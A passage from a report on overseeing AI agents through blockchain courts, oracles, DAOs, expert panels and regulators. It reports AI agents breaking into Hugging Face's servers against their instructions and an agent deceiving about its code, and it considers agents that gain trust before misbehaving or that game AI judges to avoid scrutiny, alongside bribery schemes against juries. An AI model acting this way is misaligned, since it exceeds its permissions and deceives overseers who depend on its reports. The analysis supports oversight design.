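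| Legal liability | Can reach a reviewer's other assets years later, and criminal law adds prison | Slow, and needs proof that a court will accept |

A reviewer who earns $300,000 a year and has 20 years left to work risks losing $6 million in pay by taking a bribe. At a 10% chance of detection, this deters bribes of up to $600,000, far less than $10 million. Most of the remaining deterrence has to come from the law and the reviewer's conscience. The bribery condition leaves out conscience, so it probably overstates how easy it is to bribe an established professional. It is more reliable for anonymous validators, whom nobody has vetted.

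Reputation works well when the people who choose the reviewer want the truth. Browsers penalised Symantec heavily by rejecting its certificates, even though it had posted no deposit. But a handful of companies decide whether to give AI evaluators such as METR access, so what improves an evaluator's reputation with developers can damage its reputation with the public. A later section describes experiments in which changing who paid the auditors changed what they reported.

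Salaried reviewers also face the verifier's dilemma, because they get the same pay whether or not they read a transcript carefully. A manager can check on them by planting errors, having a second reviewer repeat some of the work, or asking to see notes. These checks cost much less than Truebit's jackpots because the employer knows who the reviewers are and can dismiss the careless ones.

One clear advantage of deposits over lawsuits is that the money is still there if the audit firm goes bankrupt. A regulator could get that benefit without a blockchain by requiring licensed auditors to post a bond in ordinary currency, holding it for several years after each report, and letting a court decide whether the auditor forfeits it.

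## Settling facts that no program can check

The gateway's record can't show whether the agent was allowed to open Monday's unexplained connection, was trying to deceive its operators or had been misconfigured, so a penalty that depends on blame needs a judgement from outside the blockchain. A smart contract could avoid the question by taking the laboratory's deposit after any outbound connection. That rule is easy to automate, but the laboratory would then pay as much for a forgotten software updater as for an escape, and it would have a good reason to keep poor gateway records.

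### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting true facts onto a blockchain, whose computers can't check them. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, some early Bitcoin developers called bringing in outside data "cheating" because it conflicted with full decentralisation.

The paper describes several attempts to solve this problem. A service called Oraclize used trusted hardware to show that data had arrived unaltered from its source, but this did not show whether the source was right. Another, Orisi, combined answers from many reporters, but reporters can collude, and if they are anonymous, one person can pose as several. A source that people already trust works best in practice. If a university signs a degree certificate and puts it on a blockchain, anyone can check the signature, and few would suspect the university of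 inventing the degree. In the Monday case, the equivalent would be a signed statement from investigators whom both sides trust, so the blockchain would add little to an ordinary oversight team.

### Paying jurors to agree

Designers who don't want to rely on particular investigators usually let a group of token holders vote as jurors. A flat fee fails for jurors, as it does for checkers. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that jurors paid this way could vote at random. Most systems therefore pay jurors who vote with the majority and penalise the rest.

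This relies on a Schelling point, a choice that people make because they expect others to make it too. In an example from *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020), people have to pick the same square without talking to each other, and most will pick the only black one. The designers hope that jurors will likewise choose the true answer because they expect other jurors to choose it.

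Suppose seven jurors have to decide whether the agent committed a breach. A juror who votes with the majority earns $10, and one who votes against it loses $20.

| A juror's vote | Most others vote "breach" | Most others vote "no breach" |
|---|---|---|
| "Breach" | +$10 | −$20 |
| "No breach" | −$20 | +$10 |
| "No breach", with the bribe explained below | +$15 | +$10 |

None of these payoffs depends on what the agent did. Suppose it committed a breach and all seven jurors know it. If each expects the others to vote "breach", an honest vote earns $10 and a lie costs $20, so nobody gains by lying alone. But if each expects the others to vote "no breach", an honest vote costs $20, so nobody gains by telling the truth alone. Both outcomes are stable, and the jurors' expectations determine which one they reach.

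Jurors will probably expect each other to be honest in an obvious case, but in a difficult one they may do better by guessing what the others think than by reading the evidence. At these stakes, a juror who is less than two-thirds sure of voting with the majority expects to lose money, so the hardest cases are the least attractive to careful jurors.

A briber can exploit the same payoffs with a conditional bribe. To get a "no breach" verdict, the briber promises $35 to every juror who votes for it, but only if the majority votes "breach". A juror who votes "no breach" in the minority then loses $20 and receives $35, for a net gain of $15, compared with $10 for voting with the majority. If most others vote "no breach", a juror already does better by joining them. Jurors who care only about money will therefore all vote "no breach", and the briber will owe nothing because the majority didn't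 vote "breach".

The briber has to convince jurors that the money exists, but $105 is enough because at most three of the seven can be in the minority. A smart contract could hold the money, so jurors would not have to trust the briber. Secret voting helps only if the votes stay secret, because the bribe contract can check any votes the system publishes. Real jurors may refuse the bribe because they have scruples or expect an appeal to overturn the verdict. Still, the deposits are a weaker guide to the cost of corruption than the bribery condition in the previous section suggests, because jurors who lie together end up in the majority and lose nothing.

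### Kleros

The best-known court of this kind is Kleros, which runs on Ethereum. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, explains how Kleros works. Would-be jurors deposit Kleros's token in one of several specialised courts. When a dispute arrives, the software draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. They vote without seeing each other's votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose it share the fees and the deposits that the others lose.

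Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a jury of 3 would grow to 7, 15 and then 31. This makes an ordinary bribe much more expensive. A conditional bribe for 31 jurors would need a reserve of only $525 at the stakes above, though the briber would also have to win every appeal. If someone buys a majority of the tokens, the remaining users can split off and run their own version of the system.

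*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* reports that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than 1,000 disputes by the start of 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) lists the main kinds, including insurance, escrow payments and whether an item belongs on a curated list. The same paper says Aragon Court, a similar system, had resolved fewer than 50 disputes.

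These figures show that people will use such a court, but they don't measure how often it is right. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so it was only a conjecture that its jurors converge on the truth. Checking whether an item meets the published rules of a list is also much easier than working out why an AI agent opened a connection.

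### UMA and Polymarket

A larger record comes from Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA to determine the result of each bet. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750. If nobody posts an equal bond to dispute it within a set period, the answer stands. Otherwise, holders of UMA's token vote, with one vote per token they have staked. Those who vote for the losing answer forfeit part of their stake.

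This usually works without a dispute. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's records and counted 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning the voters found that someone had proposed an answer before the event was settled.

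In March 2025, token holders upheld a wrong answer in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. People had traded about $7 million in the market. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", someone else disputed that answer, and the token holders voted for it. According to *Accord*, one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome.

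Since an answer needs 65% to pass, other voters must have backed "yes" too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when they can see a large holder backing a falsehood, and it recommends secret ballots. UMA hides votes until voting ends, but a large holder can still announce a position beforehand.

Malwa (2025) reported in CoinDesk that Polymarket admitted the market had been settled too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds. Polymarket stood by UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found that none of the participants seemed to have made much money from it. That might be evidence against a planned attack, or it might mean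 that the attacker had a motive other than money, in which case a deposit would be less of a deterrent.

The votes are concentrated enough for this to happen again. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the top 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to pass an answer. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the voters' deposits at the time. In 24 markets, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the stake needed to control the vote. The attacker would have risked little of that stake, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct and penalises those who voted against it, even if they were honest.

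Liu and colleagues would fix this by letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of voters who backed a false answer. In their simulations, about $480 in extra pay for voters was enough for 99% of the markets that deposits could secure, even if checking a market cost each voter an average of $4, or 20 minutes' work at $12 an hour. Twenty minutes might be enough to find out whether two governments have signed a deal, but Wijk and colleagues needed six days and a great deal of AI help to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

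Their proposal also assumes that every question has a definite right answer, but some of Polymarket's don't. More than $200 million changed hands in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and bettors disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters ruled "no". Angry traders complained of subjective judgement and concentrated power, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

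People agreed on what Zelensky had worn but disputed whether it counted as a suit. Liu and colleagues accept that such cases provide no clear basis for confiscating a voter's stake. The laboratory could have the same problem. Everyone might agree that the operator told the agent to "fetch the latest version" and that the agent then opened a connection to fetch a software update, but still disagree about whether the operator had authorised it to leave the test network.

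Better wording helps, but whoever writes it gains some control over the result. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators had issued, most of them after registering the question with the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. In AI oversight, a company that could clarify the meaning of "breach" after an incident could sway the verdict without bribing the jury.

### AI models as judges

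AI models are much cheaper than juries. An AI tool that UMA built answers a question for about half a cent, and a UMA vote takes two to four days (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Some designers propose having several models vote so they can correct each other's mistakes.

Kota tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Three models from different companies received the same search results for each question and had to answer yes or no. Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 83% of the time. The models tended to fail on the same questions. Meta's model was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek's model got wrong.

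In a second version, the models read each other's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76%. Kota blames confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the drop must have another cause, possibly the different instructions the models received.

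Still, when all three models in the first version agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 98% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, and Kota proposes sending the rest to people.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information from before UMA's ruling. The best model agreed with UMA in 90% of cases and the worst in 71%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a model would have earned credit for repeating the mistaken ruling on the minerals deal. Kota's study has a similar limitation because it uses Kalshi's rulings as the right answers.

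Neither study included anyone trying to mislead the judges, but *The Cognitive Penalty* (Rizvi, 2026) did. Its judge was Qwen-3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. The model had to decide whether proposals complied with the constitution of Optimism, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on how to run it. Rizvi copied ten proposals that had passed and added to each copy a "sustainability clause", which would let the project's foundation take tokens from holders who hadn't voted for six months. The model was supposed to approve the originals and reject the copies. Rizvi also included one controversial real proposal, and ran all 21 proposals 20 times with the model's step-by-step reasoning on and 20 times with it off, for 840 runs.

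| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the originals | 100% | 75.5% |
| Rejected the altered copies | 100% | 68.5% |
| Gave no valid ruling, all proposals | 0% | 26.7% |
| Average time | 12.8 seconds | 226.4 seconds |

Rizvi's conclusion that small models should judge without lengthy reasoning rests on results too narrow to support a general rule. Nearly all the failures with reasoning on were runs that produced no valid ruling. Rizvi counted a run as failed if the model used up its limit of 8,000 tokens, so a higher limit might have let some of those runs produce one. The altered clause led the model to a wrong ruling in three of 200 runs, and the model's stated confidence was as high in those runs as when it was right.

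The perfect score with reasoning off is also limited evidence, because all ten copies contained the same clause. Running each copy 20 times shows that the model reliably recognises this clause, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

Rizvi wants many validators to run the same model and counts the model's consistency as an advantage, because validators have to agree before the blockchain can act. But if every copy always gives the same answer, text that produces a wrong answer from one will produce it from all of them. Anyone can download Qwen-3.5-9B and privately try different wordings until one produces the wrong answer they want. The risk is greater in AI oversight because the agents under investigation write much of the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, one AI reader did not make clear that an agent's description of its code was deceptive.

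### An expert panel

In the Monday case, a panel of investigators could privately ask the engineer about the updater, read the agent's full instructions, and request the outside server's records. Anonymous token holders, by contrast, can vote sensibly only on evidence that the laboratory is willing to show to strangers. If the panel found that the agent had misread an ambiguous instruction, it could say so and recommend a smaller penalty than for deliberate deception.

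Written reasons also make appeals more useful. If the panel relied on the gateway's address list and the list was wrong, the laboratory can point to the mistake and a second panel can check it. Kleros brings in more jurors on appeal, but pays them for matching the majority, whether or not they address the mistake.

Prediction markets offer a modest precedent. Kota describes how Kalshi's staff settle markets by checking sources named in advance, and refer ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Users know whom to hold responsible, but they have to trust Kalshi, and the committee's error rate is unknown.

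Panels are small, so an attacker has fewer people to corrupt. Three members can decide a case on a panel of five, and they are easy to find, unlike anonymous jurors. However, panel members have more to lose than jurors, who risk their deposits.

The experts' mistakes may also overlap, as the AI models' did. If seven experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Many of the people who can interpret an AI agent's transcripts have worked at the same few companies and research groups, so the real figure is probably in between. Adding an accident investigator or a bank's security engineer might help more than adding another AI researcher.

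Cost is harder to fix. Five experts at $2,000 a day each would cost $60,000 for a six-day case. If a single panel spent six days on each of the 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI, it would need 480 working days, or about two years.

A panel therefore needs a way to choose its cases. Kota's rule could help. AI models would clear the incidents on which they confidently agree, and people would hear the rest. But an agent trying to escape notice would aim for that confident agreement, so the panel should also hear a random sample of the cases the models cleared.

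## Deciding the rules by token vote or by appointed bodies

A panel can't decide whether Monday's connection was a breach until somebody has defined a breach. At present the laboratory does this. It wrote the agents' instructions and the gateway's settings, and could rewrite both within a day. Advocates of decentralised oversight would give this power to a wider group, usually the voting members of a DAO.

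Some rules suit a vote better than others. Allen and colleagues ask which decisions in AI development outsiders could usefully take part in. They think a model's internal architecture is a technical matter, and that early training uses too much data for anyone to gather meaningful opinions on it. The values a model should follow are a better subject for a vote, because expertise alone can't settle them. Testing falls in between, because the score a model must reach before release depends partly on what the test measures and partly on how much risk people will accept. Engineers should probably write the gateway's list of permitted addresses, but people outside a laboratory have a stake in whether it may run 1,000 agents unattended over a weekend.

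### Ways of counting votes

Most DAOs give each token one vote, on the theory that people with more at stake should have more say. Anyone can buy tokens, often anonymously, and so buy votes. Quadratic voting is meant to limit the advantage of wealth by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens.

Suppose a DAO votes on whether to let the laboratory's agents make outside connections. An investor with 10,000 tokens is in favour, and 150 people with 4 tokens each are against.

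| Voting rule | Votes in favour | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 | 600 |
| Quadratic, with one account per person | 100 | 300 |
| Quadratic, with the investor posing as ten people | 316 | 300 |
| One vote per verified person | 1 | 150 |

Under quadratic voting, the 150 people win comfortably if the investor keeps the tokens in one account. If the investor splits them among ten accounts of 1,000, each account has about 31.6 votes, for a total of about 316. Splitting a holding equally among *k* accounts multiplies its votes by the square root of *k*. With 10,000 accounts of one token each, the investor would have 10,000 votes, the same as under one vote per token. Without an identity check, quadratic voting therefore mostly penalises people who honestly keep their tokens in one account.

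Counting people instead of tokens also requires proof that each voter is a distinct human. Allen and colleagues call the existing methods imperfect and say that identity checks conflict with the privacy blockchain users expect. They mention that Sam Altman co-founded World, a blockchain-based identity system. If a public vote on OpenAI's rules relied on World, Altman, who is OpenAI's chief executive, would have a stake in the system that verifies the voters.

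Most token holders don't have time to study proposals. Delegation lets them assign their votes to a representative and take them back later. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites research showing that this can raise turnout but also concentrate power, because a few well-known delegates collect most of the votes. Conviction voting gives people more votes the longer they hold their tokens. It favours committed members over recent buyers, but it also makes it hard to change course quickly, which would be a problem after a dangerous incident.

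### How DAOs vote in practice

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs on Ethereum, chosen in May 2024 for their large treasuries. Of these, 36 require holders to register before they can vote. On 1 September 2025, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens in 32 of the 36. They had registered about 19% of all tokens at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 4% at ENS, which assigns readable names to Ethereum addresses. Turnout cannot exceed these shares and may be lower, since registered holders do not have to vote.

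Some of the causes are safeguards. In 15 of the DAOs, holders must lock up their tokens for a fixed period to register. The designers wanted voters who care about the long term, but the rule also shuts out people who can't afford to have their money tied up. Other safeguards are missing. A company's unsold shares carry no vote, but Pahari and colleagues found that tokens held by the treasury carried votes in one DAO, and tokens that insiders had not yet earned carried votes in five.

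A few accounts cast a large share of the votes. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier research on Compound, a lending service, which found that as few as three voters cast a majority of the votes on an average proposal. At Uniswap, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), although concentration fell gradually over the period it covers. These figures count accounts rather than people. Power may be less concentrated than it looks, because a large account may belong to a delegate who represents hundreds of holders, or more concentrated, because one person may control several accounts.

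Insiders have an advantage too. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes a study of 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of them, or about 66, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to steer decisions alone. In the rest, they would have needed allies. The same paper cites evidence that people who manage proposals trade on what they know about them, beating the market by 9.5%. Gazi's *In Code We Trust* argues that concentrated control gives participants good reason to behave this way.

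*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) studied DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, and found that most approved more than 90% of proposals. According to the paper, this could indicate either trust or centralisation. An inspector who approved 90% of AI models would raise the same doubt, but could publish reasons.

A hostile buyer can also take control of a vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a companion study of the same 48 DAOs. Someone acquired enough votes in Synthetify's DAO to pass a proposal that sent its treasury to the proposer. The attack needed no software bug, because the contract counted the votes correctly and carried out the result. The usual defence is a delay between a proposal and the vote, which gives other holders time to react. Eleven of the DAOs wait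 between one and seven days, but eight don't wait at all.

An AI laboratory that bought control of a DAO would want to weaken a safety rule rather than take the treasury. If a delayed release costs the laboratory $3 billion, as in the earlier bribery example, and a controlling share of the DAO's tokens costs $200 million, buying the tokens is much cheaper than obeying the rule, and might even be legal.

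### Who can overrule the voters

Because of such attacks, most large DAOs withhold some power from voters. In 13 of the 48, only approved accounts can make a proposal. Anyone can make one at Maker, but the official voting site displays only those that Maker's core team puts forward. Thirty-eight of the DAOs let either the proposer or a designated authority cancel a proposal. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoes make a DAO more secure but defeat the purpose of decentralised governance.

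The designated authority is often a security council, a small group whose members must jointly sign before it can act. These groups also handle emergencies, when a vote would be too slow. In July 2023, after an attack on Curve, another cryptocurrency exchange, its emergency group stopped token rewards to the affected pools of money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) lists this case along with an emergency pause at Aave, a lending service. The paper classifies the Aave pause as delegated authority rather than collective governance, even though the members discussed it afterwards.

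The DAO, the fund that prompted Buterin's essay, had no adequate procedure for handling an emergency. In June 2016, after it had raised $150 million, someone exploited a flaw in its contract and drained money from it. The contract had run as written, so the withdrawal was valid under its code, but most of the Ethereum community thought it was wrong. They adopted a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules, which reversed the loss. A minority refused to install the new software and continued the original blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

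People settled the crisis by arguing about what was fair, and they overrode a contract that had been promoted as impossible to override. They could do this because the loss consisted of entries on a blockchain, which they could change. Changing a blockchain would not delete files that an AI agent had copied from somebody's server.

*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research plan for the Cardano blockchain, proposes defining such powers in advance. An emergency committee would have a defined scope and a time limit, and an ordinary vote would later ratify or reverse its actions. The plan also raises the question of whether an override weakens trust even if nobody uses it. It probably does, since everyone then knows whom to lobby or threaten. But The DAO's case suggests that people will improvise an override if none has been planned.

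### Designs for governing AI agents

Three proposals apply these ideas directly to AI agents, with very different answers to who makes the rules.

*Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes ETHOS, which would list agents in a global registry on a blockchain. An agent that met benchmarks, such as those for privacy or bias, would receive a compliance token that it couldn't sell or transfer. Auditors would post stakes, and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) would make the governing decisions. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) adds that ETHOS sorts agents into four risk levels and would let an AI system bear limited legal liability, backed by insurance. Legal scholars dispute making AI systems liable, which could also let the company that built the agent pass on some of the blame.

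ETHOS is an untested outline, and it leaves open how to keep its DAOs from ending up like the ones above. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for a platform that supervises agents, includes an optional connection to an ETHOS-style registry. A DAO would have to approve changes to an agent's risk level or permissions, though pilots with a single customer could opt out. Common technical standards are also at an early stage. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents. Only two were final, though developers sometimes use drafts in working products.

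*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) lets agents make many of the rules and divides power among three branches. Agents propose and vote on working rules, such as budgets and deadlines, and record them as smart contracts. Ordinary software then does the work within those contracts. Humans judge misconduct, and each agent has a human owner who bears its penalties and receives its rewards. Humans also write a constitution that the agents can't change, covering matters such as minimum stakes, how many votes a decision needs, and when to freeze an agent's work. Built-in "clerk" agents run the debates and turn the agents' decisions into code, and the design largely assumes that these clerks are honest.

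Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent is aligned with its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave acceptably. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this theory well. The agents all worked for OpenAI, which had not asked for a break-in, and their reasoning showed they knew it was not allowed. Making OpenAI pay would have given it a reason to supervise the agents better, but it would not have aligned them.

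AgentCity is the only one of the three with an experiment. Ruan and Zhang implemented it on an Ethereum-compatible blockchain and registered their test plan in advance. Between 50 and 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. The experiment tests whether they divide the work, write useful rules and stay aligned with their owners as the number of agents grows. Even a complete success would show only that the agents cooperate under these rules in an artificial economy, not that people harmed by the agents' decisions would accept the rules as fair.

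*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a longer working paper that has not been peer reviewed, adds a "Judicial DAO" to hear disputes and illustrates the design with an imagined cross-border payment. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when participants would have reason to accept a DAO's decisions. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, and the larger scheme has its own NETX token, so they have an interest in the scheme's adoption.

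*Resourced Authority*, with its rival markets for running and halting an agent, gives agents no vote at all. In each period of operation, each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its payments:

score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In the paper's example, five supporters pay 4 units each, for a score of (5 × √4)² = 100, and one objector pays 36 units, for a score of 36. The supporters win with only 20 units in total because the formula favours broad support. The agent may start if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and leads by a set margin. It must stop if the lead later falls below a second margin, which can be smaller. As with quadratic voting, a person who could pose as several people would gain influence. If the objector split the 36 units among three identities, the score against the agent would be 108.

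The designers prove that, under certain assumptions, authorisation depends on how broad and strong the support is, rather than on wealth alone. One assumption is that everybody knows how much the agent's operation is worth to everybody else. The designers offer proofs but no trial. They also leave a large problem unsolved, since a capable agent could win over the people who are supposed to control it. It might behave well only until it had earned their support, or simply persuade them.

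*Resourced Authority* limits its design to agents with a definable community and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. It excludes general-purpose chatbots, weapons and anything that could cause catastrophic harm. In those cases a safety limit has to take priority, and no payment can raise it. Experts outside the market would certify that limit, so an appointed body would make the most important decision. The laboratory's weekend test probably falls outside the design's scope too, since nobody can be sure of reversing an escape.

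### Asking the public without a blockchain

The best-known attempt to let the public write rules for an AI model, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), used votes but no tokens. It adapted Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic uses, in which a model gives feedback on answers by comparing them with a written list of principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public submitted guidelines for this list and voted on them. The researchers then selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution, and trained and evaluated a model on it.

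Allen and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the model's performance as equal or superior, but cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule, which can leave a minority with principles it rejects. The researchers also had considerable influence, because the four people who led the project turned the public's statements into the constitution themselves. Whoever rewrites a rule can change its meaning, as the clarifications on Polymarket did. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

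Other companies have run similar projects. Google DeepMind used language models to draft statements that people with opposing views might all accept. OpenAI funded a series of experiments. One of them, Inclusive.AI, used DAO-style voting with underserved groups to test how token distribution affected the results and people's sense of fairness. According to Allen and colleagues, these projects showed that public opinion shifts often, participants may not be representative, and polarising questions are hard to resolve by adding up answers.

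The survey concludes that developers have explored community governance of alignment but not put it into practice. It suggests this is because AI companies have little incentive to give up control. A better voting formula would not change that. Bittensor, a decentralised network for training AI, does use token votes, but to run its sub-networks and distribute rewards.

Allen and colleagues also point out that none of these voting methods needs a blockchain. An ordinary server can calculate square roots and keep a list of delegates, and half of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied already vote off-chain. A blockchain would add a public history of the rules, so that a company couldn't change them secretly, but publishing a dated copy, with a hash that outsiders keep, would do nearly as well. A blockchain can also carry out the result of a vote automatically, but only for things on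 the blockchain, which don't include the model.

### Boards and regulators

Company boards can already set many of these rules. A board can read confidential test results, question the engineer responsible and change a rule the same afternoon. But shareholders usually choose the directors and expect them to look after the company, so the owner of the server that the agent contacted is not represented. Some AI companies have adopted structures meant to protect the public interest, but Allen and colleagues write that these have proved vulnerable to pressure for profit from large stakeholders, including those who control the computing power that the companies need.

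A regulator has a better claim to represent the public. An elected legislature can define its powers in a statute, courts can review its decisions, and citizens can vote for a different government without owning shares. But citizens vote on many issues at once, so their consent to any particular AI rule is weak. A national regulator also has limited authority over a model that people use in a hundred countries.

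Companies can capture regulators as well as DAOs. A regulator depends on the companies it oversees for much of its information, and its staff may hope to work for them one day. Buying control of a DAO can take an afternoon, and the purchase may appear on a public record. Winning over a regulator usually takes longer and involves named officials whom a court or newspaper can question, but the influence may be harder to see because nobody has to buy anything. Neither method is safe against a company with billions of dollars at stake, but a legislature can replace a captured regulator, whereas regaining control of a DAO may require buying back its votes.

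Even the market in *Resourced Authority* may need a regulator to get started. Its designers accept that a commercial company won't volunteer to let outsiders halt its product, so one option they propose is to require participation by law, much as clinical trials run under monitoring boards that protect patients.

### Whose consent

Each of these methods obtains the consent of a different group. A token vote obtains it from the holders who take part, and a board answers mainly to shareholders. A public consultation like *Collective Constitutional AI* records the views of the people its organisers reached but doesn't bind the company. A regulator has the indirect consent, through elections, of one country's citizens, including those who own no tokens or shares.

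Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI designed the July test, yet the agents attacked its servers. If a DAO had set the rules for that test, Hugging Face could have bought tokens and voted, but it had no reason to expect that it would become a target. A vote restricted to "affected people" has the same difficulty, since somebody must draw up the list before anyone knows whom the system will affect.

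People who objected to Ethereum's hard fork could keep using the original blockchain without the majority. If an escaped AI agent attacks someone's server, the owner can't opt out in the same way. The right to buy a vote is worth less to that person than a right to be told about risky tests and to object without paying. A legislature can give that right to everyone in its territory, while a DAO could do so only if its token holders agreed.

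## Enforcing a decision and stopping a system

Suppose a panel rules that Monday's connection was a breach. It fines the laboratory $5 million, orders a halt to the weekend tests until engineers have repaired the gateway, and tells the laboratory to warn the owner of the outside server. A smart contract could collect the fine, but the other two orders depend on people obeying them.

### What a contract can reach

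Collecting the fine is easy if the laboratory has already posted a deposit. The panel's members sign the verdict, and the contract checks their signatures and transfers the money within minutes. A contract can also hold back a payment or reject transactions from an agent that has lost its registration.

But a laboratory can still disobey if it is willing to lose its deposit. If a delay costs the laboratory $1 billion a month, as in the earlier bribery example, it would lose less money by forfeiting a $100 million deposit than by stopping for three months.

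Stopping the 1,000 agents is harder because they run on the laboratory's own machines, which a blockchain cannot control. Allen and colleagues suggest a financial substitute, in which developers would lose their stakes if they failed to prove they had trained a model in line with a community's vote. Such proofs are not yet feasible for large models, and even if they were, the penalty would not stop the machines.

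Hardware could enforce a decision automatically. For example, a controller could cut power to the machines unless it received permission every hour, signed by five of seven outside organisations. But the laboratory owns the building, so its electrician could bypass the controller, and its staff could rent machines elsewhere. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, and a law would have to forbid bypassing the controller. A court order works without a controller because the court can fine or jail the directors named in it if they disobey. It can also bind the cloud company or the electricity supplier. A controller would speed up the enforcement of a legal power without replacing it.

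### Nobody to order, or nobody who can obey

A court order works only if somebody is in charge of the system. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine AI systems that may have nobody in charge. They argue that ordinary rules, from licences to prison sentences, all work by telling someone what to do. The authorities must have jurisdiction over that person and be able to identify them and check whether they have complied. The person's compliance must also change what the system does.

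Hu and Rong name two ways enforcement can fail. In an accountability gap, the authorities can't find anyone responsible for the system. For example, an anonymous developer might take a downloadable model that strangers have modified, run it on computers rented without giving a name, and let it hold its own money. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can find the person responsible, but that person can't change or stop the system.

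The police might be able to stop an anonymous agent by unplugging its server, even if they can't identify who is behind it. They might also be able to find a developer who has published a contract that nobody can withdraw. One legal proposal would have AI systems operate through companies with human owners. Hu and Rong think this would give the authorities someone to sue, but that punishing the owners would not necessarily stop the agents.

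Neither gap exists at OpenAI or in the imaginary laboratory while the models stay on the company's machines. Hu and Rong's argument therefore doesn't justify replacing oversight teams at such companies, though it would apply if someone stole a model or the company released it for download. The proposed remedy may also be dangerous by the same argument, because an oversight scheme that runs on code nobody can change would itself have an incapacitation gap.

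### Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's deposits to hide who is paying whom. According to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, nobody could change the contracts after their launch. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the contracts kept processing payments.

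The authorities couldn't switch Tornado Cash off, but they still made it less useful. Research that Hu and Rong cite found that transaction volume fell sharply after the sanctions, because the companies that people used to reach the service complied.

American courts have since made the legal position less clear. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to sanction Tornado Cash's unstoppable contracts, because contracts that nobody can own or control are not "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list the following March.

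Prosecutors have had more success against people. In August 2025 a jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. CVJ.CH reports that the jurors could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, which each carry up to 20 years. The judge has set a second trial for April 2027 and has not yet ruled on Storm's request to overturn the conviction.

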